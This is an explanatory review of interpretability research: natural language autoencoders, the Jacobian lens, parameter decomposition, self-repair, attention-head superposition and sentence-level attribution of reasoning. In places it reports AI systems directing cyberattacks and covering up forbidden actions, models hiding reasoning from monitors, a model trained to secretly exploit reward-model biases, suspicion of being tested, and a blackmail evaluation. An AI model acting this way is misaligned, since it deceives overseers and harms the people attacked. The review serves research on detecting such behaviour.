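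Anthropic described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into components. It now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people monitor models mostly by reading their output and written reasoning, and this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to do such things and can't wait for a complete theory.

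### The case for full reverse-engineering

Nanda's team called reverse-engineering one bet among several and did not say that others should stop. But the team wanted to judge this work by its results on tasks too. Nanda himself is more pessimistic. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead, because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

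In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans that might work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both points are probably true of science in general, so they don't settle how one field should divide its effort.

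Potts had made a more specific argument a few months earlier. He conceded that he still could not point to a safety success for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of behavioural testing in the near term. But he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial, so he would also invest in interpretability for the long term. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 failed in roughly this way within months, although a simple direction was enough to partly repair them.

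*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises pursuing understanding and practical results together. It argues that if every method has to beat simple alternatives on a task, researchers will keep the methods that do so, whether or not those methods help anyone understand how the model works. The essay gives the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, as an example of a method that achieves neither understanding nor practical results.

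### Turning an activation into text

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead rewrites an activation as a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One training step works like this:

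1. Run the model on some text and record its residual stream h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Give h to the first copy, the *verbalizer*, by inserting it into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description z.
3. Give only z to the second copy, the *reconstructor*, which produces a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the error |h − ĥ|².

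The reconstructor can learn from the gradient of the error, as an SAE does. That gradient can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of discrete words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write those that led to smaller errors.

The researchers measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs explained 60% to 80%.

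This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Two copies of a model could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. The descriptions stayed readable, but their form, and perhaps some of their content, comes from Claude's guesses about how language models think. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

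To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On one, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that an NLA is better than other methods.

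Editing a description can also change what the model does. For the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. Opus 4.6 then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost something or that the plan also exists elsewhere in the model.

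### Plausible but false descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training didn't reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about its details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

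Readers can check a statement about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' error rates don't cover such statements, which they tested indirectly by varying how much a situation resembled a test. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected anything. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the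 model openly expressed it.

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned "Russian" long before the answer began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples in the data.

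They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included an invented Oxford paper about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. With access to an NLA, AI agents could discover the motive without seeing the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. SAEs trained on the same general text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them. However, explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

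NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. An NLA uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new method is much simpler. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents things in the same way as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, replaced that assumption with a measurement. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's stream at that token and every later one. This gives a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix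 J per layer, and defined

> lens(x) = softmax(U norm(J x))

where x is the stream at that layer, U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The average removes effects specific to one text. Suppose a small step in one direction changes the logit of "spider" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three texts, while a step in another direction changes it by 0.6, −0.5 and 0.05. The averages are 0.3 and 0.05, so only the first direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The lens lists the words an activation favours on average. When Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange".

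The lens also provides a direction for each word, which researchers can use to change the model's activations. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

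Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the numbers directly, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the animal exchanges worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8".

Only a small part of an activation is readable in this way. The researchers took vectors for concepts and split each into a part made of a few lens directions, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the first part for another concept's brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

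The model can still use the same information in ways the lens doesn't capture. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap. The lens is also limited to single-token concepts, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

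The researchers compare the readable part to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain holds the few things a person can report and reason about. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *Verbalizable Representations* is easier to defend as a paper about a method than as one about minds. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes a similar view, that the lens is finding something significant whether or not the analogy holds. The invited commentaries include one by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache and one by Nanda, who repeated some of the findings on an open model. *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT 2* reports less success on a much older and smaller model.

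The experiment most relevant to monitoring removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on simple classification hardly fell, but accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero in the strongest version of the experiment. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The lens therefore seems to capture some of the reasoning that a model would otherwise put into words, and that Lindsey worries people will no longer see.

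In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions have very noisy slopes, which spoil a plain average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also calculates the slopes by relevance propagation, the approach behind the RelP method for ranking neurons, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

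### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the older goal of finding a model's true parts, but looks for them in the weights. Activations show what a model computed on a text, while the weights are what does the computing. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version in January 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey a cheaper one that June. The cheaper version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

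> W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c reads its input along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the training objective favours sets in which each text needs only a few pieces. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2, and a text rarely makes both inputs active. One split has a piece for each input, so a typical text needs only one piece. Another has a piece that reads the sum of the inputs and a piece that reads their difference. These two pieces add up to the same matrix, but a typical text needs both.

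To find out which pieces a text needs, a small additional network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the piece is multiplied by

> g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and a piece with g = 0 shrinks by a random amount. The objective penalises three things: a difference between the pieces' sum and the original weights, a change in the model's output after the random shrinking, and high importance values. A piece can therefore get a low importance only if the model works about equally well with any amount of it.

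Decomposing the weights could solve two problems that limited attribution graphs. If the pieces add up to the original weights, the graphs would not need error nodes. The matrices that produce queries and keys are also weights, so the same method could explain why a head attends to a token instead of treating its attention as fixed.

So far the method has worked mainly on very small networks. The first version needed a full-sized copy of the model's weights for every component and was very sensitive to its settings. The second needed less computation and was more robust, but it was still tested on toy models. In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to transformers. They recovered the two steps of a toy induction circuit, and in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, they found components related to golf and basketball. These results are far from a full account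 of GPT-2, and the models that worry safety researchers are vastly larger.

Researchers also have no settled rule for grouping the pieces, though a real mechanism may consist of many simple ones in several matrices. A stronger penalty on importance gives a different set of pieces, much as a different dictionary size gives different SAE features. The pieces are only as general as the texts used to find them, because a piece that matters only in rare situations may look unnecessary in other texts.

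### What each method can locate

| Method | What a researcher gets | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of one activation | Which part of the activation the description reflects, and which components produced it |
| Jacobian lens | A list of words, each with a direction to change | Which components wrote the direction, and anything without a one-token name |
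| Parameter decomposition | The pieces of the weights that a text needs | Whether the pieces found in small models can be found in large ones |

An NLA's verbalizer is a whole language model, so it might infer things from an activation that the studied model never worked out. Apart from the rescaling, a lens is a fixed linear map, which leaves much less room for invention, but it produces unconnected words, whereas an NLA can write statements such as "the user is really a Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that NLAs might miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

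Researchers can also combine the new methods with older ones. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the answer, so the researchers doubted that the model had planned to deceive. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, in which an "ends in 91" feature from the original question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. They had a hypothesis from the descriptions, but needed the graph of individual features to show where the model's answer came from.

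## Behaviour that fell between the chosen components

Ablation, or removing one part of a model, works best if the rest of the model carries on as before. In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2 small's name movers, and eight other heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

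### Parts that compensate for one another

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, on 1,209 prompts about facts. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

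An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

| Component | Adds to the answer's logit | Adds after head A is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| A later MLP block | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Removing head A lowers the logit by only 0.8, although A was contributing 2.0. Later components make up the other 1.2, with head B adding 0.7 more and the MLP block subtracting 0.5 less. Someone who looked only at the total change in the logit would underestimate A's contribution by more than half.

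McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of compensation. In one example, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, both kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the loss. The response was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

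In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads and on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, even heads in the last layer, which have no later head or MLP block to compensate for them.

The cause there was normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that depends on the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller factor amplifies everything that remains. If S is the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, then

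> change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at roughly 30%, and warn against treating that figure as precise.

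Single neurons also contribute to the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, one neuron in the last block restored at least 10% of a particular head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Such neurons often work like the MLP block in the table, by cancelling less when there is less to cancel. Different neurons do this on different texts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

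The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so a correction factor would not work. But Rushing and Nanda think the problem mostly doesn't undermine circuit research, because researchers only have to decide whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Researchers are most likely to misjudge borderline components.

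*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to the two negative name movers, the heads that lower the logits of names. When the name movers are removed, these two heads attend less to the name and suppress it less. The heads that Wang and colleagues called backups use a different mechanism.

Cancelling is also common when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors would score close to 0. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the strength of the next layer's reversal changed with it. The pattern was absent from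 an OLMo model 5% of the way through training but had appeared by 21%.

A feature that an SAE finds after one layer may therefore be partly gone after the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern, is where researchers worked out the name circuit and tested much of the method for finding circuits.

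### Work that several heads share

A circuit diagram gives each attention head a role. This would be misleading if heads, like neurons, took part in many unrelated computations and each computation were spread across several heads. Chughtai and colleagues were looking for this arrangement, called attention-head superposition, when they began their study of factual recall. They describe how two heads could in theory do three tasks.

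This might happen if head 1 adds 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "Rome", while head 2 adds 1.5 to "Madrid" and 1 to "Rome" (the numbers are again invented). When only head 1 is active, the model outputs "Paris", and when only head 2 is active, it outputs "Madrid". When both are active, "Rome" gets 2 and the other two get 1.5 each, so the model outputs "Rome". Neither head produces "Rome" on its own, and a researcher who studied either one alone would mistake its contribution to "Rome" for noise.

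Nobody has shown a case this clean in a real language model. Adam Jermyn and colleagues, who suggested the idea in 2023, thought they had a toy example but later decided that it wasn't quite one. The evidence since then is mostly indirect:

- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) learned a set of smaller attention units to explain what the heads do together. About 25% of the units were spread over several heads.
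- *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that never give the correct token more than about 0.8 of their attention. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse, so the apparent sloppiness seems to be useful.
- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into pieces, found that most of the pieces that produce queries and keys have some weight in every head. It calls this only indirect evidence, since a weight that isn't zero may still do nothing.

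Two of these results depend on learned units, which raises the same doubt as SAE features do. The training method may have spread a computation over several heads when the model performs it in one. Induction heads are also a counterexample, since a single head usually performs most of the induction.

There is better evidence that a head can have several functions. The induction heads in the name circuit, for example, were not performing their usual one. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw the "backup" name movers copying names while the main ones were intact. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups started copying names in the original task too. They had looked like backups only because earlier heads had already copied the names in that kind of sentence.

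### Circles for days and months

Most SAE research has treated a feature as one direction with one number, its activation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some concepts need more than one number. A concept that takes two numbers to describe, such as location by latitude and longitude, might still be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation of the coordinates could split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

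An SAE tends to hide a multidimensional feature by covering it with many separate directions, such as one for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday", which a researcher then reads one at a time. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features whose directions were similar and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on the researchers' measure of being truly two-dimensional.

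To see whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a map from the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle,

> point for day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If Monday is day 0, its point is (1, 0) and Wednesday's is about (−0.22, 0.97). The researchers then moved the point from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole output, so these two dimensions contain nearly all the information the model uses about the starting day.

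The circle alone doesn't make a model good at the task. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, while Mistral answered 31 and Llama 29.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to "February". Engels and colleagues had concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Small transformers trained only on clock-style arithmetic do add by rotating around circles, so one might have expected a larger model to move six steps round the months.

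They showed this by patching. Inserting activations from "6 + 8 =" into layer 18 of a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting activations from the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this second patch produced the expected sum (or the sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. The circle was visible at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt, where the adding happens, a circle for the answer appeared only from about layer 22.

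This is consistent with the 2024 experiment, which used slightly different models. Moving the point on the circle changes the starting month, so the answer should change however the model then adds. But the experiment couldn't show that the model uses the circle to add. Llama also represents the numbers it adds on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the adding, in groups that each handle one period. The explanation therefore needs both neurons and features of more than one dimension, but not the circle of months that first drew attention.

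Engels and colleagues had also seen "very early on Monday" sit slightly towards Sunday on the circle, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift, but it was tiny. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. They then pushed Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the day up to halfway to the next one on prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

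Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so they describe the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Weekdays are an easy case for that conclusion because there are only seven, and colours or temperatures might well behave differently.

If they are right, an SAE with one feature per day loses mainly the order of the days, which is less than the circle suggested. For concepts that really are continuous, the theory in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) says an SAE can either represent the whole curve with a small group of features or cut it into tiles, each with its own feature. Someone who reads the tiles one by one won't see the curve. Engels and colleagues found few other readable examples and couldn't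 tell whether few exist or their search was too weak.

### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

Attribution graphs and head circuits explain the choice of one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it reads each one back as input. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argued that methods built for a single pass through the network are too fine-grained for reasoning this long, and analysed sentences instead. It studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

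Their main method tests a sentence S as follows:

1. Cut the text just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Do the same with S left in.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that replaced S with a sentence of a different meaning.
4. Measure how much the final answers differ between the two sets.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning first headed towards 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the model's chance of getting the right answer jumped. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not show that this sentence was important because the model had not yet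 done any of the conversion.

Across all 20 solutions, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. Many calculations are more or less inevitable once the plan is written. Some attention heads also focused their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads.

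Bogdan and colleagues tried a third method, blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on each later one. Its results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. With a correlation of this size, the methods could still often disagree about a particular sentence.

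### Token, sentence or paragraph?

Other researchers divide the same kind of text differently. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) looks at "forking tokens", the few places where a model could easily have written something else, such as "2023" instead of "2024". *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) prefers sentences because the same token can play different roles in different contexts. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the options and finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step, although splitting at paragraph breaks seems to be the most common choice.

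*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) defends its choice of paragraph breaks by noting that they make up only 2% to 3% of positions in incorrect solutions, yet 18% to 35% of the positions where the model is least certain what to write next are at a break or within two tokens of one. The comparison probably overstates how concentrated the uncertainty is around breaks, because windows of that width could take in 10% to 15% of the text. Most of the uncertain positions are elsewhere in any case.

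The sentence-level results have drawn criticism too. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that the attention-blocking method can remove only whole sentences, one at a time. It also points out that the method measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens rather than the effect on the sentence the model wrote. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the method's scores with the logical links a reader would see between steps. The scores predicted those links no better than choosing the nearest steps did. The scores may be faulty, or the model may not rely on the logical links in its text.

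Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They split solutions at paragraph breaks and defined a step's importance as

> chance of reaching the same final answer with the step − chance without it

They estimated both by having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark changed nothing, though it looks as important as the second, which uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. Language models asked to pick out important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for the job helped a lot on incorrect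 solutions and much less on correct ones.

Sometimes no step in a model's reasoning stands out as decisive. When Du and colleagues switched on a small model's thinking mode, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the model starts writing. This is a slight overstatement, because every repeated attempt still wrote out its reasoning and may have needed to. But if nearly any route leads to the right answer, a search for the decisive token, sentence or paragraph will find none, and the explanation has to come from inside the model.

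The dispute is partly about purpose. Paragraphs suit someone who wants to interrupt a model and redirect it, because stopping at the end of a paragraph leaves complete text behind, but explaining why the model wrote "2024" requires looking at the individual token.

### Which behaviour researchers chose

The best-known circuits cover a short list of tasks: copying a name, recalling a capital or a sport, making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated sequence and doing small sums. Researchers also reuse one another's tasks. McGrath and colleagues used the CounterFact prompts, which Meng's team had written for editing facts, and *Copy Suppression* reused the name task. Sharing tasks makes results easy to compare, but a component's label can then depend on one kind of sentence, as it did for the backup heads.

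Studies of longer text have filtered their examples in new ways. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. In the thinking mode, Du and colleagues left out solutions of more than 600 steps to save computation, which removed 19% of the solutions in that mode. Both studied mainly maths, where anyone can check the final answer. Few published circuits cover behaviour without such an answer, such as a model gradually giving way to a persistent user or an agent working for a week.

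Experiments have shown that ablation understates the role of heads and layers, that reading SAE features one at a time hides the order of the days of the week, and that forcing an early answer misses a decisive plan. The evidence on head superposition is only suggestive. There is hardly any evidence either way on long conversations because few people have studied them, and that lack of study isn't evidence that a method fails.

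The usual defence of studying simple cases is that every science starts with them. Geneticists learned a great deal from fruit flies before they could say much about people. In interpretability, this approach worked for self-repair, which Wang and colleagues noticed in one artificial sentence pattern and others then found in larger models and on ordinary text. Arithmetic with months shows the risk. Researchers had a well-tested algorithm from small networks trained on clock arithmetic, and it was natural to guess that larger models used it too. The guess was wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, and researchers found that out only by going back and checking the larger model.
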